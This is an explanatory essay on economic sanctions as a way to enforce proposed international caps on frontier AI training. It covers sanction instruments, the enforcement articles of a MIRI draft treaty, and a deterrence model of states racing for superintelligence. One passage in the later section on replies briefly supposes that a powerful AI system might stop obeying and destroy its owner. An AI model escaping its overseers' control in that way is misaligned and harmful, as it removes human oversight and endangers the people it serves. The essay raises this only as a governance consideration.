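# Economic sanctions as a response to violations of AI agreements

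## What economic sanctions are and what an AI agreement would limit

Economic sanctions are restrictions on trade, finance, investment or travel that one or more governments impose on a state, firm or person for a political purpose. Governments have used them against invasions, nuclear programmes, coups and human rights abuses, often because they wanted a response stronger than protest but short of war. Researchers and some politicians now propose international limits on the development of advanced AI. Anyone who drafts such a limit has to decide how the other parties should respond when one breaks it, and sanctions are an obvious option.

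As far as public reporting shows, no binding international limit on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) was in force in December 2026, so no state has broken one and there is no direct evidence of how well sanctions would work in response. The evidence has to come from other disputes, mainly those over the weapons programmes of Iran and North Korea, Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the sale of AI chips to China.

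### The instruments

In writing on sanctions, the sender is the state or coalition that imposes them, and the target is the state, firm or person they are imposed on. Writers agree less about which measures count as sanctions. Some include only financial penalties and embargoes. *Hit It with Your Best Shot* (Kilcrease, 2026), a study of 20 cases of US economic pressure for the Center for a New American Security, includes any economic measure that puts political pressure on a target, such as tariffs and export controls. The broader definition suits AI better because a ban on selling chips, the measure that bears most directly on AI development, is an export control.

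Financial sanctions include asset freezes and bank cut-offs. An asset freeze stops owners from moving or selling property within the sanctioning countries' reach. In 2022 the United States, the European Union and their partners froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Russia still owns the money but cannot spend it. A bank cut-off bars a bank from a payment network or from dealing with the sanctioning countries' banks. In March 2022 the EU ordered SWIFT, the Belgian service through which banks send each other payment instructions, to drop seven Russian banks.

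Other instruments affect trade. A trade embargo stops nearly all commerce with a country, as the US embargo on Cuba has done since 1962. An import ban shuts out particular products. In 2017, for example, the UN Security Council banned member states from buying North Korean coal. A tariff taxes imports but leaves the trade legal. Most tariffs are ordinary trade policy, but some come with a political demand, like the extra 25% that the US put on Indian goods in August 2025 because India was buying Russian oil. An export control bans the sale of listed goods, software or services abroad, or requires a license for it. In 2025, China put export controls on rare earths, a group of metals that makers of magnets and electronics need. According to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026), the controls were a response to US tariffs and cut supplies to the US and other countries.

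A visa ban, finally, keeps named people out of the sender's territory. Under the Magnitsky Act of 2012, the US refuses entry to Russians it holds responsible for the tax adviser Sergei Magnitsky's death in custody. Visa bans and asset freezes on named people or firms are the usual forms of targeted sanctions, which are meant to hit those responsible and spare the rest of the economy.

Sanctions also have costs for the country that imposes them. Kilcrease calls the belief that they are costless a myth. Firms lose the sales that sanctions prohibit, and the government needs staff to trace shipments and shell companies.

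### Who may impose them

Under Article 41 of the UN Charter, the Security Council can order every UN member state to apply sanctions. This requires nine votes out of fifteen and no vote against from any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The veto is a serious restriction for AI because the US and China lead the field, and either could block sanctions on itself or on a friendly country.

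A coalition can act without the Council, as the EU and the G7 group of rich democracies did against Russia, but its sanctions bind only people and firms under its members' jurisdiction. Coalition members can also have vetoes. The EU, for example, can adopt sanctions only if all 27 members agree. A single state can act fastest, and if its market or currency is important enough, it can add secondary sanctions, which penalize third parties outside its jurisdiction for dealing with the target.

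In both cases, the rest of the world may keep trading with the target. Kilcrease calls a country that undermines the pressure in this way a "sanctions spoiler" and notes that allies as well as adversaries can be spoilers. The effect of the sanctions depends on whether the participating states together control what they want to deny.

### Four aims

Senders use sanctions for different purposes, often several at once. They may want to deter violations by threatening a penalty, or to coerce a target by imposing a penalty until it reverses what it did. They may also want to constrain the target by denying it the money or equipment it needs, whether or not it changes its behaviour, or to signal to the target, other states and their own voters that an act was wrong. Kilcrease similarly distinguishes pressure meant to alter a state's behaviour from pressure meant to limit its capabilities "without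 an expectation of behavior change".

The distinction matters because a sanction can fail at one aim and succeed at another. Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. Four days later the Security Council imposed an almost complete embargo, but it failed to coerce Iraq into leaving, and a US-led army drove Iraqi forces out early in 1991. The Council then kept the embargo in place and made lifting it conditional on Iraqi disarmament. After the invasion of 2003, American-led inspectors found no significant stocks of chemical or biological weapons and a nuclear programme that had been decaying since 1991. UN inspections and air strikes deserve part of the credit, and Iraqi civilians suffered terribly under the embargo. Still, the embargo worked far better at limiting Iraq's weapons building than at freeing Kuwait.

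Whether sanctions work can be judged only once the sender has named their aim. Kilcrease asks governments to do this in advance and to write down the conditions under which they would admit failure. In the AI case, sanctions could do much more to constrain a state than to coerce it. Even if no penalty would persuade a state to stop training a forbidden model, being unable to buy chips might delay the training by a year or reduce its scale.

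### What a limit on AI would measure

A usable limit needs something that inspectors can count. Most proposals count training computation, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer spends on producing a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation: one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. (FLOP per second, a different quantity, measures the speed of a chip.)

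For the language models now in use, a rule of thumb gives the total:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the word fragments it trains on. For each token, training uses about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens, with 37 billion parameters active for each one. Six times the product of those numbers is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

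*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US organisation that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The paper estimates that DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3 and released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The cap would therefore forbid new training at a scale that a Chinese company had already passed with a model anyone could download.

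Counting is practical because of the hardware. Training consists mostly of multiplying very large tables of numbers, which can be split into many small pieces. AI chips have thousands of arithmetic units that work on the pieces at the same time, and very fast memory to supply them with data. Ordinary processors are far slower at this work. However, one chip is not nearly enough. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip of 2023 and 2024, can do about 10^15 operations per second, and a real training run might get 40% of that. At this rate, the arithmetic is as follows:

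| H100 chips | Time to reach 10^22 FLOP | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 289 days | 79 years |
| 16 | 18 days | 5 years |
| 1,000 | 7 hours | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days |

Newer chips shorten all these times. But a developer who wants to train well beyond the cap needs thousands of chips, usually close together, because they must exchange results at every step. Ten thousand H100s with their cooling draw more than ten megawatts. Scher and colleagues' verification scheme relies on the fact that the chips are expensive and specialised, that few companies can make them, and that a large group of them uses enough power to attract notice.

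Scher and colleagues concede that this measure has a weakness. Developers keep finding better algorithms and data, so a model trained with 10^24 FLOP in a few years will be more capable than one trained with 10^24 FLOP today, perhaps much more. Nobody knows at what scale the danger begins, either. Their proposal therefore sets the cap low, leaves room to change it, and restricts some AI research as well. Research is much harder to count than chips, so a sender that wanted to punish forbidden research would have more trouble proving it had taken place.

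### What a breach could look like

A state might violate an AI agreement by hiding a data centre. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, nobody could keep more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent in other chips, outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and fit into two ordinary AI servers, so a violation could be as small as a third server or as large as an undeclared site with tens of thousands of chips. Small violations would be easy to miss, but each would matter little. A large site would matter a great deal, but other governments might learn of it through intelligence they could not publish, and the accused state would deny it. Governments considering sanctions would have to convince one another that the violation had happened before sanctions could start.

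The breach could also take place in a declared building. An operator might tell inspectors that its chips were running existing models for customers, which the agreement would allow, while using them to train a new one. It might also split one long run into several and report each as a separate project below the cap. The table shows that ten thousand H100s would pass the cap in three days. The product of the run is a file, which the operator can copy and store anywhere. Economic pressure can close a site and stop the next run, but it can hardly make a state forget how to build the model, and outsiders would struggle to confirm that it had deleted every copy. The time to effect, meaning the delay between a breach and the point when sanctions impose serious costs, could easily be longer than the breach itself.

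A government may openly defy the agreement by announcing that it will train whatever AI systems it likes, perhaps because it thinks a rival is cheating. The countries imposing sanctions then don't need to prove a violation and can act at once. But the threat of sanctions has already failed to deter that government, which has presumably considered the cost.

Withdrawing from an AI agreement may not breach it, since many treaties contain an exit clause. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and North Korea invoked that clause in January 2003. If an AI agreement had a similar clause, a state could lawfully end its inspections and start a very large training run the day after the notice period ended. The remaining parties would then have to decide whether to punish something the agreement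 permitted.

In any of these cases, the violator might be a company rather than a government. Countries imposing sanctions could then target the company and its executives, at least until it became clear that the state was protecting them.

### Where AI agreements stood in December 2026

A binding treaty on AI already exists, but it does not cap the computation used to train models. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law for signature in September 2024. Two years later it had 21 signatures, including those of the US, Canada and Japan, according to the Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026, according to the treaty's list of parties. The EU's own AI Act does not cap training computation either. It attaches extra duties to models above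 a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but developers may still train them.

Pressure for something stronger rose sharply in September 2026, when world leaders met at the United Nations. Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They ask companies for mandatory testing before release, and ask UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds. The signatories included Germany, Canada, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the US or China. In the same week, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, while President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026).

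Supporters of an agreement want different things from it. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety but thought it was too late to ask for a pause (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, publicly urged developers to "pace the frontier", and the heads of several rival companies backed the idea but did not help work out the details (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). At the Security Council, Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with systems for evaluation and verification (Xinhua, 2026, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*). Because such a ban covers how models are used rather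 than how they are trained, a state could break it with a model it already had, and cutting off its supply of new chips would come too late to prevent the violation.

Washington and Beijing agreed after a September summit to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, though Wu describes the meeting as producing no major breakthroughs. In November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to the US treasury secretary (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither agreement restricts what a laboratory may train. A day after Lawder and Chiacu's report, UN-backed talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons ended with no firm rules and two more years of discussion (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*).

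The most far-reaching proposal in the US Congress is a domestic bill, not a treaty, introduced by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar on 23 September. It would ban superintelligence permanently, pause work on the most advanced systems until a new federal department had written safety rules, and punish some violations with up to 20 years in prison. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Even if it passed, it would bind only people and companies within reach of American law.

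Smaller groups of states have moved towards common testing. On 9 November, six governments, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). They promised to develop a shared framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish findings that are not sensitive. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain hopes to go further when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and is seeking agreement abroad before it legislates at home. Its proposed Manchester Compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for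 safer AI* (2026) warns that the effort needs the support of the US and China. The far stricter treaty that Scher and colleagues propose also centres on these two countries, and they acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

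## How proposed AI agreements would use sanctions

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is unusually specific about what would follow a breach. It sets deadlines for answering an accusation, creates a body to judge it and lists possible responses, including economic sanctions. It relies mainly on chip monitoring to prevent violations and, as a last resort, on sabotage or force to stop them. Sanctions fall between the two, and the draft leaves nearly all their details to the governments of the day.

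### From complaint to sanctions

If one party suspects another of breaking the rules, it starts by notifying the suspect and the agreement's Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China. The accused state must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. Scher and colleagues adapted this step from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for the explanation, and they think even five may be too long.

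If the accuser isn't satisfied with the explanation, it can ask the Council to step in. The Council can share what it knows, ask the agreement's technical staff for a report, or send inspectors. A party with credible information can also request an inspection straight away. Once the Council approves an inspection, the accused state has 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. The accuser and the accused must both approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

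These deadlines are short for diplomacy, but a forbidden training run on ten thousand H100s could finish in three days, before the explanation was due. The Council has no deadline for its own decision.

If the Council finds a violation, it may require extra monitoring, make the violator give up AI hardware, "call for sanctions" or recommend the draft's "Protective Actions", which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware. Violations can involve conduct other than training. For example, a government would breach the agreement by jailing an engineer for reporting a hidden data centre, and the Council could call for sanctions in response.

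The parties could decline a call for sanctions. The model is again the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which the conference of member states can recommend collective measures against a serious violator. In November 2023 the conference recommended that members stop supplying Syria with certain chemicals and equipment. This was more than six years after the first attacks that the convention's investigators attributed to the Syrian air force, which took place in March 2017. A two-member council could act much faster than a conference of more than 190 states, if both members agreed.

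Under Article XII, any party may take Protective Actions without waiting for the Council if there is "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. The party doesn't have to prove intent, because the draft treats unauthorised AI development beyond the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Before taking Protective Actions, the party should normally try trade restrictions or economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

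But the article makes an exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations", which would surely include a training run that will end within days. A party could therefore skip sanctions in the case that worries Scher and colleagues most. Sanctions would be more useful against slower breaches, such as building an undeclared data centre or refusing to admit inspectors.

### What the draft leaves open

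The draft does not specify which sanctions apply to which breaches, so a government with one server over the limit and a government with 50,000 hidden chips would both face unspecified "sanctions". No party has to impose sanctions, even after the Council has called for them, so each could leave the expense to the others. The draft also does not say when sanctions should end, although a party that takes Protective Actions must publish the conditions under which it will stop.

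The proposed treaty's ban on retaliation does not seem to cover retaliation against economic sanctions. The parties promise not to answer proper Protective Actions with "reprisals or sanctions", but Article XII treats economic sanctions as a step that comes before Protective Actions. Read literally, the treaty would bar a party from retaliating after a justified air strike destroyed its data centre, but would let a party under a chip embargo cut off rare earths in return. Scher and colleagues probably didn't intend this, and adding one sentence to the treaty would fix it.

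The most serious gap in the draft is that the US and China, the two countries best able to break the agreement, could each block the Council from calling for sanctions against them. The Council decides by consensus, and the draft makes no exception when a member is accused. If the US trained a model above the cap and China complained, the Council would need US consent to approve an inspection of the US data centre, then to find that the US had violated the treaty, and then to call for sanctions. Any country that later joined the Council would have the same veto.

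Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

Under the AI draft, the US and China would have to rely on their own intelligence. Each would run a separate verification effort, and the technical staff would have to give both countries all the information it collected. China could therefore discover an American breach and respond with its own sanctions. But it could not get a collective verdict, so other governments would have to choose between the Chinese and American accounts.

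Scher and colleagues defend the Council's design because it reflects which states hold power, and they expect strong states to join only if the agreement serves their interests. That is reasonable, since neither of the two countries that lead in AI would be likely to sign a treaty that let others vote for sanctions against it. But this design means the Council could call for sanctions on any party except those two.

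### Pressure on states outside the agreement

Countries that don't sign would face an economic penalty from the first day, without any complaint or verdict. Article VI forbids parties to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment without authorisation. By default, chip sales to other parties are approved and sales to anyone else are refused. This export control is firmer than any of the draft's measures against violators because every party must apply it.

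An embargo on AI chips would draw its strength from the small number of suppliers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's Technical Governance Team, which drafted the agreement, argues in a separate post that if the coalition included the US, China and their close allies, no other country could realistically produce state-of-the-art AI chips. Outsiders would keep the chips they had, but those would wear out and become obsolete. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is an awkward case because of its disputed status. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could declare itself bound by the agreement, as it has done with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

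The post also recommends banning imports of AI services from countries outside the coalition. Firms in those countries would not have to pay to comply with the agreement, so they could undercut coalition firms, which might then lobby their governments against joining. An import ban would protect coalition firms in their home markets. The post cites no article of the draft for this measure, so members would presumably have to adopt it separately. Members would also offer rewards for joining, such as access to the coalition's computing clusters and help with costs for poorer countries.

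An export ban would take a long time to weaken a country that already had many chips. For such countries, the MIRI Technical Governance Team recommends inducements and, if those fail, trade restrictions, economic sanctions and visa bans. It cites Article XII as the basis, but that article is about states trying to build superintelligence, and a state that declines to sign a treaty is not necessarily doing so. Many governments would object to sanctioning a state only for declining to sign. The post also presents North Korea as a good historical example of how to treat a holdout, although Scher and colleagues concede that the consequences did not make North Korea stop.

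A party would have to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government leaving to race ahead in AI development would be very unlikely to do this. But its refusal would be a breach, and the other parties would have up to a year to respond before the withdrawal took effect.

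Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a more systematic way to use trade in 2023. An international organisation would certify countries, rather than companies, for how well they regulated civilian AI. Participating countries would refuse goods from uncertified countries if AI had played a part in the supply chain, and could stop exporting inputs such as specialised chips to those countries. Certification could also depend on enforcing these restrictions, so a certified country that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk losing its own certification. This would give countries that might otherwise undermine the sanctions a reason to cooperate.

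Aviation already has a similar system. In May 2021 the US Federal Aviation Administration downgraded Mexico's safety rating because its regulator fell short of international standards, which barred Mexican airlines from opening new routes to the US. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023. But stopping a new air route is much easier than finding out whether a foreign manufacturer used AI to design a pump.

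A bill that Bernie Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate on 25 March 2026 would similarly make trade conditional. Its main purpose is to halt data centre construction until Congress passes AI safety legislation, but it would also put export controls on advanced chips bound for any country or entity without laws to protect people from AI's dangers, including existential ones. These controls could apply to a country that had not broken any commitment.

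States could also use pressure to secure an agreement, rather than to punish a violation of one. Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that the US must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

### Proposals that emphasise other remedies

Some proposals would act on the AI project itself. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews earlier ideas and recommends a treaty with a compute threshold, above which developers would face audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that study and test advanced models, could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. A pause stops the dangerous activity directly, which sanctions can't do. But the developer's home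 government has to enforce it, and if that government refuses, the other parties still need a way to put pressure on it.

In this literature, "enforcement" can mean controlling chips rather than penalizing states. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and sorted their enforcement measures into three groups: those that stop the misuse of monitored chips, those that keep new chips under control and those that find hidden ones. Three of the eight proposals include export controls on AI chips. The classification does not include penalties for states, and Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the response to a detected violation "is not specified".

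Governments can only impose sanctions for a breach they know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively conceals its chips, others cannot rule out hidden sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. A site at the upper end could pass the cap proposed by Scher and colleagues in about seven hours. Koopmanschap and Barten also list the caps in different proposals, which range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would violate the Scher draft, while two other proposals would allow it with a licence. Governments would have to agree on what counts as a violation before they could agree on a penalty.

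Penalties matter less if states have their own reasons to comply. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the US and China. In a companion article, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that frontier development can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. If they are right about the incentives, each country mainly needs proof that the other is complying.

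The argument will not persuade a government that expects to win the race to superintelligence. In September President Trump told the UN that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

The Sanders and Casar bill would punish violations by imprisoning people and dissolving companies, but it takes a diplomatic approach to other countries. According to Roll Call, the new AI department would work with the State Department to seek international agreements on a ban. A president could sanction a foreign developer without the bill, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 already allows the president to freeze assets and block transactions after declaring an emergency over a foreign threat.

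### The proposals compared

Measures that need no finding of guilt could take effect fastest. A chip ban on outsiders and trade restrictions on uncertified countries would already be in force when a crisis began. Sanctions for a breach would normally follow an accusation, an investigation and a decision, and Scher and colleagues set no deadline for them to start.

| Proposal | Who decides | Against whom | Instruments | How fast |
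|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, Article XI | Executive Council (US and China), by consensus | Any party, but Council members can block action against themselves | Extra monitoring, loss of AI hardware, a call for sanctions | Reply in 5 days and site access in 24 hours, but no deadline for the Council |
| Scher and colleagues, Article XII | Each party for itself | Any state or other actor trying to build superintelligence | Trade and asset restrictions and visa bans, normally before Protective Actions | No waiting period |
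| Scher and colleagues, Article VI | The treaty itself, with case-by-case authorisation | States outside the agreement | Refusal of AI chips and chipmaking equipment | As soon as the treaty is in force |
| MIRI Technical Governance Team | Coalition members | States outside the agreement | Import bans on AI services, then wider sanctions on holdouts with many chips | No timetable |
| Trager and colleagues | A certifying organisation, with member states applying the restrictions | Uncertified countries | Import bans and export controls | While a country lacks certification |
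| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Network of AI safety institutes | Developers above a compute threshold | A pause in development | When the institutes judge the risks unacceptable |
| Sanders bill, March 2026 | US government | Countries and entities without adequate AI laws | Export controls on advanced chips | After enactment |
| Sanders and Casar bill, September 2026 | US government, through a new AI department | People and companies within reach of US law | Prison and dissolution, with negotiations abroad | After enactment |

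## When a threat of sanctions deters a breach

Most of these proposals leave the choice of sanctions until someone has broken the rules. A government tempted to break an AI limit would make its own calculation earlier, by comparing what it could gain with the sanctions it expected. A simple model of that decision, similar to those economists use for crime, has the government breach the limit if

B > p × q × (1 − r) × Σ δ^t c

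B is the gain from the breach, p is the chance that other states detect it, and q is the chance that they impose sanctions if they detect it. The sanctions cost the violator c per year. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later costs count for less. If δ is 0.9, each year of delay reduces a cost's weight by a tenth. The sum (Σ) runs over the years t in which the sanctions hurt the violator. The chance that the gain lets the violator escape the sanctions is r, for example because its new AI systems free its economy from foreign suppliers or make its armed forces too strong for other states to defy.

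### A worked example

Suppose that p is 0.8, q is 0.6, c is 10 and δ is 0.9, and that sanctions impose costs from year 1 to year 5. The units are arbitrary but must be the same for B and c. The discounted costs add up to 36.9. A breach leads to sanctions 48% of the time, so if escape is impossible (r = 0), the expected cost is about 17.7. The threat then deters a breach worth 15 but not one worth 30. If r is 0.5, the expected cost falls to about 8.8 and the threat deters neither.

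With r at zero, the other parties could still deter the breach worth 30 by raising both p and q to just over 0.9, or by raising the annual cost from 10 to 17. With r at 0.5, better inspections and firmer alliances would not be enough, because even certain detection and certain sanctions would produce an expected cost of only 18.4.

In an AI agreement, p would depend on the size of the breach and how well the state hid it. Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate of how many chips a determined state could hide suggests that 0.8 is too high for a covert site. The value of q would depend on which state broke the agreement. The draft by Scher and colleagues gives the US and China vetoes, so each would mainly have to fear action the other took alone. Clauses that trigger sanctions automatically, which a later section covers, are meant to raise q.

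The model treats B as fixed, although some sanctions reduce it. A state that loses access to replacement chips gets less from a forbidden AI programme, even if it never regrets starting one. The model also treats a government as a single rational decision-maker. A ruler who expects to lose office soon may care little about costs five years away. Lowering δ from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the expected cost in the example from 17.7 to 6.6.

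### Time to effect

The example assumes that sanctions hurt within a year, which is fast. In December 1990, four months into the embargo on Iraq, the economists Gary Hufbauer and Jeffrey Schott told Congress that the embargo would force Iraq out of Kuwait but might take more than a year (Drezner 1999, *The Sanctions Paradox*), and the coalition went to war the next month.

Delay does limited damage to deterrence if the violator stays vulnerable, but far more if the violator's position improves while the sanctions take hold. The table uses the numbers from the example and adds a second case, in which the violator has a 25% chance each year of permanently escaping the sanctions.

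| Years in which sanctions bite | Expected cost with no chance of escape | Expected cost with a 25% chance of escape each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 17.7 | 8.6 |
| 2 to 6 | 15.9 | 5.8 |
| 3 to 7 | 14.3 | 3.9 |
| 5 to 9 | 11.6 | 1.8 |

The 25% chance of escape is only an illustration, since nobody knows the true figure. But slow penalties are unusually ill-suited to AI. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A training run that takes 29 days now would take about ten days on the same chips a year later on the low estimate, or half a day on the high one. A violator that kept its researchers and existing chips could therefore make a lot of progress before an embargo hurt it.

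*International Economic Sanctions* (2025), a review of cases from Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, concludes that gradual escalation and weak enforcement let targets adapt. In the model, adaptation lowers c in each later year, which is an argument for applying heavy sanctions from the start.

A sender that imposes its strongest sanctions for a minor breach has nothing left to threaten. Pauly (2025), in *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion to a book on coercion, points to research on the death penalty: someone who already faces execution for one murder risks almost nothing more by committing another. Similarly, if a third undeclared server brought a total embargo, the owner would risk little more by going on to a forbidden training run.

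*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes that a coalition of states set red lines for AI research and fix a penalty for each in advance, ranging from tighter export controls through targeted sanctions and broad embargoes to full economic isolation. All members would act together when a state crossed a line. The coalition would start work once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, so it would not need the US or China to join first. If each penalty took full effect immediately, a state would have less time to adapt but would still have something to lose by going further.

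### Can sanctions deter a race for decisive advantage?

The same proposal concedes that even complete isolation might not dissuade a superpower that thought superintelligence was within reach. This reasoning assumes that the benefits of superintelligence would be vast, would arrive before the economic costs of sanctions, and would cancel those costs. If all three assumptions are true, the threat of sanctions has almost no deterrent effect in the case where the other parties need it most.

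The prize would be a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the US think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes how a small lead in AI might grow into one. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Once AI systems can do AI research, each generation speeds up work on the next, and the leader can use its growing advantage to obstruct other countries' projects and build up its economy and armed forces. On this view, B has no obvious upper limit.

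There are good reasons to doubt that a decisive military advantage is possible. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, point out that it would require a very sudden leap in capability, since rivals could match or disrupt a gradual one. The advantage would also have to stop a nuclear-armed rival from credibly threatening to retaliate. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call it "not at all clear" that such an advantage is possible, but add that governments may act on the fear of one anyway. Governments may also act on the hope of one. In the deterrence model, B is the gain the violator expects, even if that expectation is mistaken.

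Sanctions could still hurt a state after it finishes a forbidden training run, because a trained model does not by itself give the state military dominance. A large site could finish the run before any embargo took hold, but the state would then have to use the model to design weapons, build them and learn to operate them, and it might need imported chips, materials and machine tools at each stage. The claim that a state would gain dominance before sanctions hurt it therefore holds only if AI makes this period very short, which again assumes a sudden leap.

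The claim that success cancels the costs corresponds to an r close to 1, and it is the most damaging of the three. Patell and Guest describe the problem while discussing how the US could reassure its rivals. If powerful AI brings enormous economic growth, sums that look very large today may later seem trivial. A state could therefore make a promise backed by a heavy penalty, break it once it had the advantage, and pay. If the same is true of sanctions, raising c does little to deter a violation, because the violator expects to be able to ignore them.

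### Replies to the argument

A government that fears losing control of its own AI may see little gain in a breach. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who believes AI could give a country a decisive advantage should share this fear. An AI system able to overpower every army could destroy its owner if it stopped obeying, and the rapid development that makes decisive advantage possible leaves little time to learn to control it. They add that a race could provoke a rival to attack before it lost, and that even a successful project in a democracy would give a few people enough power to overturn the constitution.

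They therefore describe the race as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does. In their illustrative numbers, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state that expects its rival to comply would lose 8 by breaching, so B is negative and no threat of sanctions is needed to deter it. But if it expects its rival to cheat, it does better by cheating too.

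Fear of losing control isn't always enough to stop a country from building superintelligence. In their example, the US sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the US does not. If the US regards Chinese superintelligence as no better than losing control, it will build. But if inspections and the threat of sanctions cut the 20% to 5%, the US would do better to wait. A threat against one country can thus help keep the other in the agreement.

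In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) calculate how much harm a state must expect from losing control before it should pause. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause, a race carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and the harm from losing control is a multiple of the value of winning safely. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little doubt that superintelligence is feasible, their formulas give a threshold of 1.6 times the value of a safe win if the rival pauses. If the rival races, a state should pause only when the harm is at least 8.9 times that value.

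Between 1.6 and 8.9, a mutual pause and a mutual race are both stable, and which one occurs depends on what each state expects the other to do. In that range, sanctions might tip states toward a pause even if they don't outweigh the whole prize. If the loser would keep 30% of the prize, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. The thresholds are higher for a state that has fallen behind, because skipping precautions gives it a chance to overtake.

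Whether governments are afraid enough is a factual question about their leaders. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* holds that Washington and Beijing are already in a "suicide region", where both know that the technology is unsafe but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. In that region, the decisive-advantage argument against sanctions would apply in full.

Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules against others. Barnett's extreme case is military force, but the reasoning also applies to sanctions and implies a high q. It works best for the founding members of an agreement. A government that joined to obtain chips or please an ally has shown much less concern, and its successor may have none. A high q also does little to deter a breach if r is close to 1.

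The decisive-advantage argument also doesn't apply to the many breaches that would bring no decisive advantage. A company that keeps a third server outside the monitored sites gains a little computing power, and a government that delays an inspection gains a few days. When B is that small, even a modest chance of modest sanctions can outweigh it. But small breaches can add up. If developers learn to train large models across many scattered sites, a thousand small groups of chips could do the work of one large data centre, and the other parties would have to treat a pattern of minor violations as a single major one.

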